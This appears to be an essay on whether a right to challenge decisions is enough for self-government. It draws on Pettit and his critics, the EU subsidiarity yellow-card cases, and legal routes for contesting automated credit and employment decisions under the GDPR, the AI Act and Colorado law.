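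Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, doubts that such standards give people as much control as Pettit promises. A policy can meet every standard that all citizens share and still be unacceptable to all of them, because each may reject it on a principle that some of the others don't hold. Similarly, a student may welcome the university's rules on grading and still reject the grade a professor gives him under them.

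In Ingham's model, a government bound by shared standards can also respond perversely to people's views. Suppose it must choose between policies X, Y and Z, and likes Z best and Y least. Two citizens share a principle that rules out Z, and one of them, Ann, also holds a principle that permits only Y. The government can't choose Z, so it chooses X, which Ann dislikes. Ann then replaces both her principles with one that permits only X, so she now agrees with the government's choice. But the two citizens no longer share a principle that rules out Z, so the government switches to Z, which they both still reject.

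In a large society, one person's change of mind is unlikely to remove a shared standard. But the example does show a gap in contestation by argument. People may all oppose a policy and still have no common reason to cite against it. A vote fills this gap because voters can reject a policy without agreeing on what is wrong with it.

Pettit's second precondition, in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), is openness about what the authorities decide and why. He wants everyone who makes, carries out or interprets the law to explain their decisions in public terms. He adds that contestation requires freedom of information, exchange and association. A traveller who doesn't know that an agency has put her on a watch list can't ask it for its reasons.

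### Three channels

Pettit identifies three channels for contesting decisions. One, the reactive channel, consists of courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and public opinion, which respond to complaints. In 2024, for example, Britain's parliamentary ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to tell many women that their state pension age was rising, and recommended compensation. The government apologised but refused to pay.

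In the representative channel, opposition parties and campaign groups object on other people's behalf. Between 2015 and 2018, the environmental law charity ClientEarth won three court cases against the British government over illegal air pollution, when few people with asthma could have paid for even one.

The regulative channel consists of rules that restrict decision-makers before anyone complains, such as constitutional limits and duties to consult. A constitutional ban on retrospective criminal laws protects people who have never heard of it, though they may still need a court to enforce it.

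In *Democracy*, Pettit (2024) lists contestation alongside the selection of officials, by election or appointment, and alongside constitutional limits and duties of justification, which he calls "disciplinary" devices. So he doesn't offer contestation as a complete system of control. A proposal to drop elections but keep the right to challenge decisions would go well beyond his theory.

### Equal, unconditional and effective

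In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control over it equally. In the book's chapter *Democratic control* (2013), he requires their influence to be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". That is, everyone must have an equal share in it, it must not depend on the goodwill of those it controls, and it must work. It must also push the government in a direction acceptable to everyone who is willing to live on equal terms with others.

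Equality here means equal access to the system, which equal rules may not provide. If everyone must pay £500 to appeal, the fee will stop only people who can't spare it.

People must not have to depend on goodwill for the channel of complaint, just as they must not for the original decision. If a ministry can dismiss an appeal panel's members, cut its budget or ignore its findings, people have an effective appeal only while the ministry lets them. The British pension complaint failed this standard because the ombudsman could investigate and recommend but could not order payment, so the women still depended on ministers. No channel is completely safe, since even the highest court needs officials to obey it. Pettit relies on the prospect of public resistance to make them obey, so a channel can meet the standard to a greater or lesser degree.

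### The tough-luck test

Pettit judges whether control is effective enough by what he calls the tough-luck test. In his 2026 wording, the test is whether even those who are unhappy with a decision have "good reason to think that it was just tough luck" that it went against them. Suppose the state decides to build a prison near your home. The system should give you reason to think that the decision wasn't necessarily due to the authorities' ill will or indifference. You could then see the prison much as you would see storm damage, as a misfortune that gives you no cause for resentment.

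The test concerns what people have reason to think, so a system can pass even if you are furious and wrongly convinced that the minister is hostile to you. It can also pass if he is hostile, provided that the system, working properly, would have put the prison there anyway. You may still try to get the decision reversed. Pettit thinks that citizens of a legitimate state should contest its decisions within the system, but he counts civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly and accept the punishment, as a way of doing so.

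This test is more sensible than asking whether people got what they wanted, since almost every public decision disappoints somebody, but it is vague in several places.

One difficulty is that a properly working system often allows more than one decision. If three sites are equally suitable and the minister picks the one whose residents he dislikes, the rules permit his choice but don't require it. If a decision passes the test whenever the system could have produced it, his choice passes, and officials can act on spite whenever there is a tie. If a decision passes only when the system would have produced it, as Pettit's wording suggests, officials need a defensible way to break ties, such as drawing lots.

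It is also unclear what the test implies for people who keep losing. Suppose a city has ten equally suitable districts and draws lots separately for a prison, a landfill and a sewage works. The chance that a particular district gets all three is one in a thousand, so residents who got all three would have good reason to suspect that the result was not due to chance. But the explanation might not be hostility either. If the city always builds on the cheapest land, its poorest district may get everything, for a reason that everyone accepts as relevant. Pettit's phrase "indifferent will" may or may not cover this case.

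Finally, the losers' reasons to believe a decision is fair depend on the evidence they have. A decision may be fair, but if the proof is in a file they can't see, they may have no good reason to believe that it is.

In the 2026 paper, Pettit sets aside institutional design and whether anyone could build a system that passes the test. Elsewhere he allows for occasional breaches if they are isolated and, ideally, open to remedy. The test seems more useful for identifying clear failures than for certifying that a system gives people enough control.

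### What can a challenger make happen?

The test also doesn't specify which powers challengers need. Suppose a council takes away a taxi driver's licence under a rule that one anonymous complaint is enough. The driver, or a tribunal that agrees with her, might have the following powers, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the driver gets | What the council can still do |
|---|---|---|
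| To comment | A chance to give her side | Ignore it |
| To demand reasons | An explanation that she can check | Keep its decision |
| To suspend | Permission to drive until the hearing | Win at the hearing |
| To send back | A new decision | Reach the same result on better grounds |
| To annul | Her licence | Apply the same rule to the next driver |
| To change the rule for everyone | Protection for all drivers | Write a different rule |

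The order is only rough because timing can matter more than formal strength. A driver who wins outright after a year may already have sold her car, so she might have done better with a power to suspend the decision. Sending a decision back can also be slow. ClientEarth had to keep returning to court because the judges left the government to write each new plan, and the new plans were also unlawful.

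Pettit distinguishes a state's discriminatory power, to treat like cases differently, from its discretionary power, to choose which laws to impose on everybody. An individual appeal protects well against the first but does little about the second, because a council that takes the licence of every driver who receives one complaint treats them all alike. Each driver might have to appeal separately unless someone can challenge the rule.

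If a tribunal decides whether the driver's challenge succeeds, the tribunal, rather than the driver, holds the power to annul. Critics of courts object to giving judges so much of this power.

### How an objection can look like a veto

The European Union divides several of these powers among different bodies in its procedure for protecting subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where its member states can't achieve an aim well enough themselves. Under *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016), the European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, must normally consult widely before proposing a law and must justify each draft. National parliaments then have eight weeks to object. Each parliament has two votes, and in a two-chamber parliament each chamber has one.

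If national parliaments' objections reach a third of their votes, or a quarter for some proposals on policing and criminal justice, the Commission must review its draft under the "yellow card" procedure. It may then keep, amend or withdraw the draft, but must give reasons. If the objections reach a majority under the ordinary legislative procedure, an "orange card", the EU's own legislators must consider them too. They can stop the proposal by a vote of 55% of the members of the Council, where national governments sit, or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament. Once a law has passed, a member state can also challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, including on behalf of its parliament. So national parliaments can object, demand reasons and force a review, but they can't stop a proposal or a law themselves.

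In 2012, national parliaments seemed to stop a European Commission proposal by objecting to it. That March, the Commission sent them the proposed Monti II regulation, which dealt with strikes that affect companies operating across borders. It was meant to reassure trade unions that companies' economic freedoms did not take priority over the right to strike, but many parliaments saw it as a threat to that right. *The story of the first ‘yellow card’* (Cooper, 2015) describes how the Danish parliament set out to organise opposition and lobbied other parliaments at a conference in Copenhagen. The objectors needed 18 votes and had 17 on the morning of the deadline. By that evening, the Belgian and Dutch lower houses had brought the total to 19. The Commission withdrew the proposal in September.

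But the Commission had not accepted the objection. According to its *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013), it found no breach of subsidiarity and withdrew the proposal because it was unlikely to win enough support in the European Parliament and the Council. Agence Europe reported in *Monti II regulation Commission backpedals* that the Council had to approve the proposal unanimously, and that several governments, including those of Poland and the United Kingdom, had told the Commission they were opposed. Cooper agrees that the proposal would very probably have failed anyway, but he calls the national parliaments the proximate cause of its defeat because they forced the Commission to decide immediately.

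The parliaments also had to frame their complaint as a breach of subsidiarity, the only ground the procedure allowed, although most of them questioned the proposal's legal basis and some feared for the right to strike. Goldoni (2014) argues in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation* for a political interpretation of the system, under which these wider objections seem more appropriate. Still, if people may object on only one ground, the decision-maker can answer them on that ground without addressing their real complaint.

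The parliaments' own power is easier to judge from cases where the Commission wanted to go ahead. They issued a second yellow card in 2013, against a plan for a European Public Prosecutor's Office, but the Commission kept its proposal. It did the same after a third in 2016, over the pay of workers sent abroad by their employers. The European Parliament (2025) counts only these three yellow cards, and no orange ones, since the system began in 2009. The Commission opposes making yellow cards easier to issue, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. A lower threshold would produce more reviews, but the Commission could still reject the objections after each one.

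### A checklist

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, proposes six tests for AI systems in governing roles, one of which is contestability, and treats failure on any of them as enough to reject a proposal. Under accountability, he includes the possibility of sanctions as well as transparency and a duty to answer for decisions. He concedes that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly. For a right to challenge, it makes sense to be strict about some conditions, since an excellent tribunal is useless to someone who never learns of the decision, and to treat others as matters of degree. The main questions to ask are:

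1. Do the people affected learn what the decision is and why the decision-maker made it?
2. Do they share standards with the decision-maker, and can they object on any of them?
3. Can all of them afford to challenge it, alone or through a group that acts for them?
4. Would a good challenge succeed even if the decision-maker wanted it to fail?
5. Can it succeed before the decision does lasting harm?
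6. Can it overturn the decision, and the rule behind it, or only produce a recommendation?
7. Does the decision-maker pay a price for abusing its power?
8. Do people who keep losing have good reason to put it down to bad luck?

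## Is the power to challenge too little for self-government?

A right to challenge could meet every condition on that checklist and still leave people living under rules they had no part in making. Many of Pettit's critics think a free people needs more, though they disagree about what is missing. Pettit wants elections as well as contestation, so some of their objections are weaker against him than they first appear, and apply more strongly to anyone who would leave people with only the power to challenge decisions.

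### Who writes the first draft?

The philosopher Robin Celikates, in a chapter of Dahl and Nexø's *To Be Unfree* (2014), argues that Pettit has replaced an old republican principle with a weaker one. The old principle was that people who must obey a law should be able to see themselves as its authors, but Pettit asks only that they can see themselves as its editors. Celikates thinks citizens would be unfree even under a government that judged everyone's interests correctly and ran an office where they could object to its mistakes, because somebody else would be making their rules. He thinks free and equal citizens need a say before a decision, and objectors get theirs only afterwards. He doesn't claim that voting makes every law a voter's own, since voters can be outvoted.

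In practice, contestation also requires objectors to prove, in a procedure the state designed, that officials neglected their interests, and he considers this shift in the burden of proof undemocratic. He also worries that citizens who leave politics on what Pettit once called "automatic pilot" may lose the skills and energy they would need if something went wrong.

Celikates mentions agenda-setting only briefly, but it limits what any veto can achieve. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed why in 1978 with a model that works roughly like this. Suppose a town spends £20 a head on parks, and its residents want it to spend £50. An official who wants to spend £90 makes a proposal, which the residents can only accept or reject. If they mind overspending as much as underspending, they will accept any figure closer to £50 than £20 is. The official can therefore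 propose £79 and win, which leaves the residents almost as far from what they want as before.

If the official dislikes parks, he proposes nothing, and the residents have nothing to veto. If rejecting his proposal would close the parks, they would accept anything under £100, so he gets his full £90. A veto gives the residents less control when the fallback is worse. A power to amend would let them cut £79 to £50, but it wouldn't help if the official proposed nothing.

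Pettit can reply that elections are meant to bring missing policies forward. He also counts agenda-setting among the ways of removing an option, so on his theory an official who could keep options from people at will might dominate them. A challenge can sometimes produce a missing policy. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least a quarter below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. But Urgenda had to show that the state was breaching an existing legal duty, and the lack of a policy usually doesn't breach one.

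Celikates's claim about freedom is hard to assess in a country of millions, where each voter is an author of the laws only in a very weak sense. His case is stronger if it rests instead on what the power to challenge lets people achieve. Even a perfect court would not give them a reliable way to put a new policy on the agenda.

### Unelected guardians and Roman tribunes

Other critics worry about who would use the power to challenge and who would judge the challenges. Jacobson and McCormick (2005), in *The Business of Democracy is Democracy*, complain that Pettit endorses institutions designed to restrain majorities but doesn't mention the danger from privileged minorities. They point out that in the United States, Southern slaveholders used the Senate against the rest of the country, and the wealthy used the Supreme Court against workers. They argue that elections don't solve this, because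 elections favour rich candidates and those the rich support. Older republics chose some officials by lot and closed certain assemblies and offices to wealthy citizens.

John McCormick developed this idea into a defence of the Roman tribunes. Only plebeians, the citizens outside the hereditary aristocracy, could hold the office. Tribunes could initiate decisions as well as challenge them, because they could propose laws to the plebeian assembly, whose decisions bound all Romans from 287 BC. In 2011 McCormick suggested an American version, with 51 citizens chosen by lot for a year, excluding experienced politicians and the richest tenth of households. Each year the members could together veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and call one national referendum.

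Pettit shares the worry about insiders, and he requires people to have an equal share in control. But McCormick is right that this requirement leaves open who should sit on the bodies that hear challenges. If their members all come from the same schools and professions, they may find the same complaints unreasonable.

Roman history also gives a reason for caution about tribunes. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed giving public land to the poor, and many rich senators would have lost land they occupied. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the proposal, and Gracchus got it passed only by having the assembly remove Octavius from office. Any one of the ten tribunes could block a measure, so opponents of reform needed to win over only one. McCormick's tribunes would be chosen by lot and decide by majority vote, which should make this harder.

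The political theorist Nadia Urbinati objected in 2010 to a wider trend of trying to improve democracy by taking politics out of it. A judge is supposed to apply a standard impartially, whereas citizens and parties also take sides over what the standard should be. She thinks theorists who model democracy on the impartial judge overlook this partisan role.

Pettit's proposals in *Depoliticizing Democracy* are a clear target for her criticism. One is to have a commission of experts and members of the public set guidelines for criminal sentences, because politicians can gain by exploiting anger at a single crime. His example is the 1988 American presidential campaign, in which George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a crime that Willie Horton, a Massachusetts prisoner, committed while on temporary release. The commission would instead weigh the overall benefits and drawbacks of different sentences.

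Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, traces such proposals to an old distrust of ordinary people, from Cicero's contempt for the Roman poor to the American founders' fear of too much democracy. He concludes that Pettit removes the people from democratic theory as an actor that can transform society.

This ancestry doesn't show that Pettit is wrong, and he would let parliament keep ultimate control of the commission. But some of his proposals are easier to defend than others. All parties can agree in advance on a rule for drawing electoral boundaries, but people disagree about what punishment is for. A commission that weighed costs and benefits would have to take a side, so Urbinati's objection applies to it much more strongly.

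### Should judges have the last word?

If courts are the main channel for challenges, it matters whether they can speak for the people. Richard Bellamy, a British political theorist, examines three arguments that they can.

One defence of judicial review is that judges reason as citizens ideally would, from principles that everyone accepts. Bellamy answers that people disagree about justice as reasonably as they disagree about religion. The American philosopher John Rawls called the Supreme Court the exemplar of public reason, but he thought it reasoned badly when it struck down limits on campaign spending in 1976. In the early twentieth century, American courts struck down about 150 labour laws, including some against child labour, in the name of freedom of contract.

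Some also argue that lawsuits give a voice to people whom elections ignore, but Bellamy points out that litigants need money and a case that fits the law, and that only the judges vote on the result. A rich litigant needs only a good lawyer, not the poorer people's votes that even a party with rich donors has to win. Suppose parliament decides where to build an airport after weighing the noise against the jobs. The residents who lost that argument may sue, but a court that reopened the question would be repeating parliament's work with fewer of the affected people represented.

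Finally, some argue that judges represent citizens much as members of parliament do, since both use their own judgement on the public's behalf. Bellamy replies that politicians have to anticipate the next election. Judges pay some attention to public opinion, but largely because they need governments and citizens to accept their rulings. In his view, whatever democratic qualities courts have come from the elected system around them.

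Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie ?*, extends the criticism to independent regulators and expert commissions. Their defenders can draw on Pettit and on the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that democracy's authority rests partly on its tendency to reach correct decisions. Roussin replies that treating politics as a search for correct answers makes a protest resemble a correction to a scientific paper and obscures the conflict of interests behind it. She also doubts that review by unelected officials counts as democratic contestation. She recalls early attempts to give this work to delegates of the people, such as Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, which voters elected under the state's 1776 constitution to check whether the government had followed it.

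Bellamy would still let courts warn parliament when a law harms people it overlooked, as long as parliament has the final say. Britain's Human Rights Act similarly lets judges declare that a statute violates rights but not strike it down. In 2007 Scottish judges made such a declaration about the ban on voting by convicted prisoners. MPs voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban, and the government later made only minor changes.

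Bellamy's argument is weakest in cases like that one. He wants the legislature to have the last word because everyone has an equal say in choosing it, but the prisoners had no say. He has a good case against giving judges the final decision when people have lost a fair vote on an airport, but the same concern for equality is a reason to let a court overrule a majority that has shut people out of the vote.

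### When is it reasonable to defer?

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) rejects arrangements that require what she calls blind deference to the people who decide for us. You defer blindly if you have no reason to expect others to decide as you would if you thought the matter over with the relevant information. For example, a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who follows her union's advice on a bill she hasn't read does not, if she has reason to think the union shares her aims.

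Free consent doesn't remove the problem. Lafont says that people who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can withdraw their consent later. Competence doesn't either, because a decision that experts consider correct may still conflict with a citizen's values. She therefore opposes giving the final decision to citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. When such an assembly splits 60 to 40, citizens outside it have no more reason to think that the majority shares their outlook than that the minority does.

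Nobody gets their way all the time, so Lafont has to explain how people can lose without deferring blindly. Legal challenge is an important part of her answer. The losers in a court case, unlike those in a secret ballot, receive reasons, which they can attack next time. A single citizen can also go to court to reopen the public debate without first winning over a majority. But Lafont denies that going to court is the highest form of self-government. A lawsuit achieves little without campaigners and a public willing to listen, though permanent minorities still need the right to sue because voting alone does little for them.

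In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) thinks that most real deference falls between those two extremes. Passengers on a sinking ship, for example, obey the captain partly because he gives the orders and partly because they can see that someone must coordinate the escape. Goodin cares about whether people use their own judgement in deciding whom to follow. He notes that Lafont would ideally like everyone to endorse every law but settles for much less, that people can contest laws and come to see them as reasonable. He adds that "Thanks for nothing" would be a natural response from someone who has just lost in court, because a right to try again may be worth little to them.

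Goodin uses a theorem that Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proved in 1969. Suppose three people are each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, you get your way unless both of the others disagree with you, which gives you a 75% chance. If everyone has a veto, you always get your way when you oppose a proposal, but when you support one, you need both of the others to agree. Your overall chance is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼, or 62.5%. So a person who cares equally about passing good proposals and stopping bad ones should prefer majority rule to a system in which everyone has a veto.

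Goodin and Lafont agree that someone who accepts majority decisions because she expects to get her way more often isn't deferring blindly. They disagree about someone who accepts them because majorities tend to be right. Goodin thinks she is governing herself, since she chose the rule by her own judgement, while Lafont thinks she has agreed to obey decisions that may go against everything she values. The theorem also gives a permanent minority little reason to accept majority decisions, because the minority's opponents don't vote independently.

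Goodin is surely right that having good reason to trust a decision-maker is different from being able to control one. A driving instructor with an excellent pupil but no brake pedal has good reason to trust the pupil but can't stop the car. People therefore need a right to challenge even when the decision-maker shares their aims. But Lafont's point also stands, because a right to challenge doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to expect decisions she could accept. The reasons given to people who lose a hearing are valuable only if the next hearing could have a different outcome.

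### Is the real wrong inferiority?

Kolodny makes a more fundamental objection, that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with being under someone's power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. The state itself can't be anyone's superior, but its officials can, because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

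Kolodny's remedy is that officials should use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own rules and answer to citizens. Citizens should also have equal influence, meaning that each has as much opportunity as anyone else for informed influence over how officials use their power. Then nobody can point to another individual who had more say. A right to challenge doesn't achieve this on its own, because an official you can take to court still has more say than you over everything you leave unchallenged, and the judge has more say than you over what you do challenge.

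Pettit replies that Kolodny's idea of equal influence requires very little of voting procedures. It compares each voter's chance of casting the deciding vote, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Suppose a town has 101 voters, and a bloc of 61 always outvotes the other 40. On Kolodny's assumption, every voter has about an 8% chance of being decisive, because that is the chance that the other 100 split evenly. So the 40 have equal influence by this measure, though they lose every time. Pettit adds that Kolodny even leaves open whether a state without equal influence could avoid making people inferior.

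Pettit's other reply is that inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, depends on people's attitudes, so it can disappear if the stronger person neither uses nor welcomes his power, or if the weaker one refuses to submit. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says that if inferiority were the problem, Torvald's complete goodwill would solve it without any change to the law. For a republican, Nora would still have a master, even if he was kind.

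That is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer Kolodny's concern about how people stand relative to one another. In a country where everyone could challenge decisions effectively but only university graduates could vote, other people would have some protection from abuse, yet they would plainly rank below the graduates. Pettit would condemn this country too, because he requires an equal share in control. His theory therefore includes much of what Kolodny wants, but a right to challenge without a vote does not.

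The two views differ more sharply over decisions made by machines. Kolodny holds that only a human being can be your superior, so any complaint would have to be about the people behind the machine. Republicans can also object to the power of the artificial agent itself.

### What the critics would add

| Critic | Addition to a right to challenge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Celikates | A share in drafting rules, including a way to propose new ones | Whoever words the proposals gains power |
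| McCormick | A veto for a body that excludes the rich | Other citizens can't vote its members out |
| Urbinati | Open party conflict over disputed standards | Politicians can exploit a single shocking case |
| Bellamy | An elected legislature that can overrule judges | It may ignore people who have no vote |
| Lafont | Public reasons that losers can use to reopen the debate | Some questions may never be settled |
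| Kolodny | Equal influence over those who decide | Formal equality allows permanent losers |

Some of these additions conflict with each other. If McCormick's 51 citizens struck down a law themselves, Lafont could object that everyone else had to accept the verdict of people chosen by lot. She would have less reason to object if they used their power to call a referendum instead, because the whole electorate would then debate the law and decide. Bellamy could also accept a referendum more easily, since every voter would have an equal say.

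Of the powers that could be added to a right to challenge, the power to propose is the hardest to do without. Better courts can make challenges cheaper, faster and fairer, but courts mostly hear complaints about what someone has already done or has failed to do despite a duty. In Pettit's model, citizens can also elect people who promise something new. People with only a right to challenge would have to wait for someone else to propose anything new, including giving them back the vote.

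## What does a person need to contest an automated decision?

Customers have no vote on a bank's lending rules, so an applicant who is refused a loan can only challenge the refusal or go elsewhere. Automated decisions, which a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself, are therefore a good test of what a right to challenge achieves on its own. Suppose Marta, a nurse in Vienna, applies online to borrow €10,000, and the bank refuses her within a minute. To contest the refusal, she has to learn that a computer made the decision, get its reasons, find something wrong with them, make her case, reach someone with the authority to change the decision, and get a remedy while she still needs the loan.

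Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, describes a similar sequence and adds that it is rarely so orderly in practice, because operators may deny responsibility, withhold information or stall. A challenge with six steps can easily fail even if each step usually succeeds. If Marta had an 80% chance of getting through each step, she would get through all six only about 26% of the time.

### Finding out

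The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires the bank to disclose that it makes automated decisions of this kind. Under Article 15, Marta can also ask whether it made one about her, and the bank normally has a month to reply. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that most people who discover such a decision do so through this right.

The strongest protections cover only a narrow class of decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "refuse" for every low score. European privacy regulators rejected this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture.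 In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's dismissal of several drivers, finding that the human role had been little more than symbolic.

A bank can also buy its scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decided. A German woman whose loan application had failed asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, SCHUFA could have withheld the reasons for a score on the grounds that it made no decision, and the lender that did decide wouldn't have known them.

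Colorado's new law, signed in May 2026, uses a wider definition. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, even if a human makes the final choice (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

### Getting reasons

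Article 15 also entitles Marta to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. As Rijo notes, a company that claims its method is a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

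The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is easy for a company to provide and for a customer to understand, but it may not help her challenge the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, and applies even when a human makes the final choice. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports a political agreement that May to delay the act's implementation. The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for systems like the one Marta's bank uses until December 2027 at the latest. Since Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, it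 probably won't help her much before then.

When a decision goes against a consumer in Colorado, the company must send her a plain-language description of the technology's role in it within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The state's attorney general must settle the details in rules by the time the law takes effect. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* says the August draft of these rules requires companies to give the principal reasons for the outcome and rejects vague references to "internal policies".

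Specific reasons make a decision much easier to contest. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill imagines a job applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information". The applicant can't do much with that. If the employer says it recorded four months of relevant experience and requires twelve, the applicant can check the record, ask what counts as relevant, or dispute the requirement.

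### Reaching someone who can change the answer

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on Marta's consent must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

The regulators read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so a bank that lacks an exception breaks the law even if nobody complains. The Commission tried to change this reading in amendments it proposed in November 2025. Britain has gone further and, since February 2026, has permitted most significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In Pettit's terms, this moves protection from the regulative channel, which restricts decision-makers in advance, towards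 the reactive channel, which depends on someone complaining.

Laws that grant a right to contest leave much of it undefined. The GDPR doesn't specify how senior the human reviewer must be, what standard to apply or how soon to decide. The reviewer also works for the bank, so Marta's first appeal is to the company that refused her, though she can then go to the data protection authority or a court. Colorado gives consumers a right to "meaningful human review", but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* points out that it applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If lenders can decide for themselves what is reasonable, a right meant to control them will depend on their goodwill.

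Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks a credible second look needs accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress, not just a human somewhere in the process. An appeal to the bank's own staff can be accessible and even effective, but it is hardly impartial. How often people use these rights, and whether human reviewers correct mistakes, are separate empirical questions.

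### Getting a remedy in time

The last step can be slow, as it was in the case that led to the largest penalty so far under Article 22. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought a collective complaint for more than 170 Uber drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which stopped them from earning anything through the app.

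In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. By October, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, but there was no final ruling yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

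The drivers needed an organisation to take up their case. An administrative fine this size should make other companies more careful, but it goes to the state, so a driver who lost his income in 2019 has to claim compensation separately. He may also have left the job years ago. Marta would be in a similar position if she won her case after her landlord had sold the flat she wanted to furnish.

Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, he must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. A consumer whose lender ignores her request has to rely on the attorney general to act, though she may also have a claim under the state's older discrimination law.

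### What does "€300 more" prove?

Suppose Marta gets through the early steps and the bank writes, "We would have approved you if you earned €300 more a month." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to someone's data that would have led to a different decision. Software can find one by trying small changes to the data until the decision changes, so the bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

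The letter is useful if Marta wants to apply again. She could take extra shifts or ask for a smaller loan and see whether that helps. Researchers call this recourse. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and tries to get a better one in future, rather than contesting it by arguing that it was wrong.

The letter gives Marta very little evidence for a challenge, because the bank would send the same one whether its model had judged her correctly or not. Suppose the bank lends only to people it estimates have more than a 90% chance of repaying. Its model gives Marta an 88% chance on her income of €2,100 a month, and would give her just over 90% at €2,400. Her true chance might be 88%, in which case the bank has applied its own rule correctly, or it might be 94%, because the model misjudges nurses whose pay varies with their shifts.

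There is an exception if Marta earns €2,500 a month but the bank has mistakenly recorded €2,100. If the letter says she needed "€2,400 a month", she will see the error at once, but if it says "€300 more", she may conclude that she needs €2,800 and give up.

Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has miscalculated her debts as a share of her income. An explanation that stated the required ratio would expose the mistake, but the bank might just as easily send her one about something else. Huang and Grote recommend showing her the record and asking whether it is right. Both the GDPR and the Colorado law already let people see and correct their data.

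### Four levels of contestability

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a more general account of what explanations can prove. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a person with data *x* will repay, and let *τ* be the threshold above which the bank lends. Given her data, the correct decision is to lend if *p*(*x*) is greater than *τ*. But the bank has only its model's estimate of *p*, and its record of *x* may contain mistakes. Its decision can therefore be wrong because the model is wrong, the record is wrong, or both.

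They distinguish four levels of error, listed here from the weakest grounds for a challenge to the strongest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misestimates the chance of repayment for someone with data close to Marta's | An explanation showing that a factor pushes the estimate in an implausible direction |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes the wrong decision about someone with data close to Marta's | A counterfactual, or a rule the model follows, that conflicts with common sense |
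| Epistemic contestability | Marta's true data did not warrant this refusal under the bank's own threshold | Proof that the record is wrong, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Normative contestability | Marta would in fact have repaid | New evidence that the model never considered |

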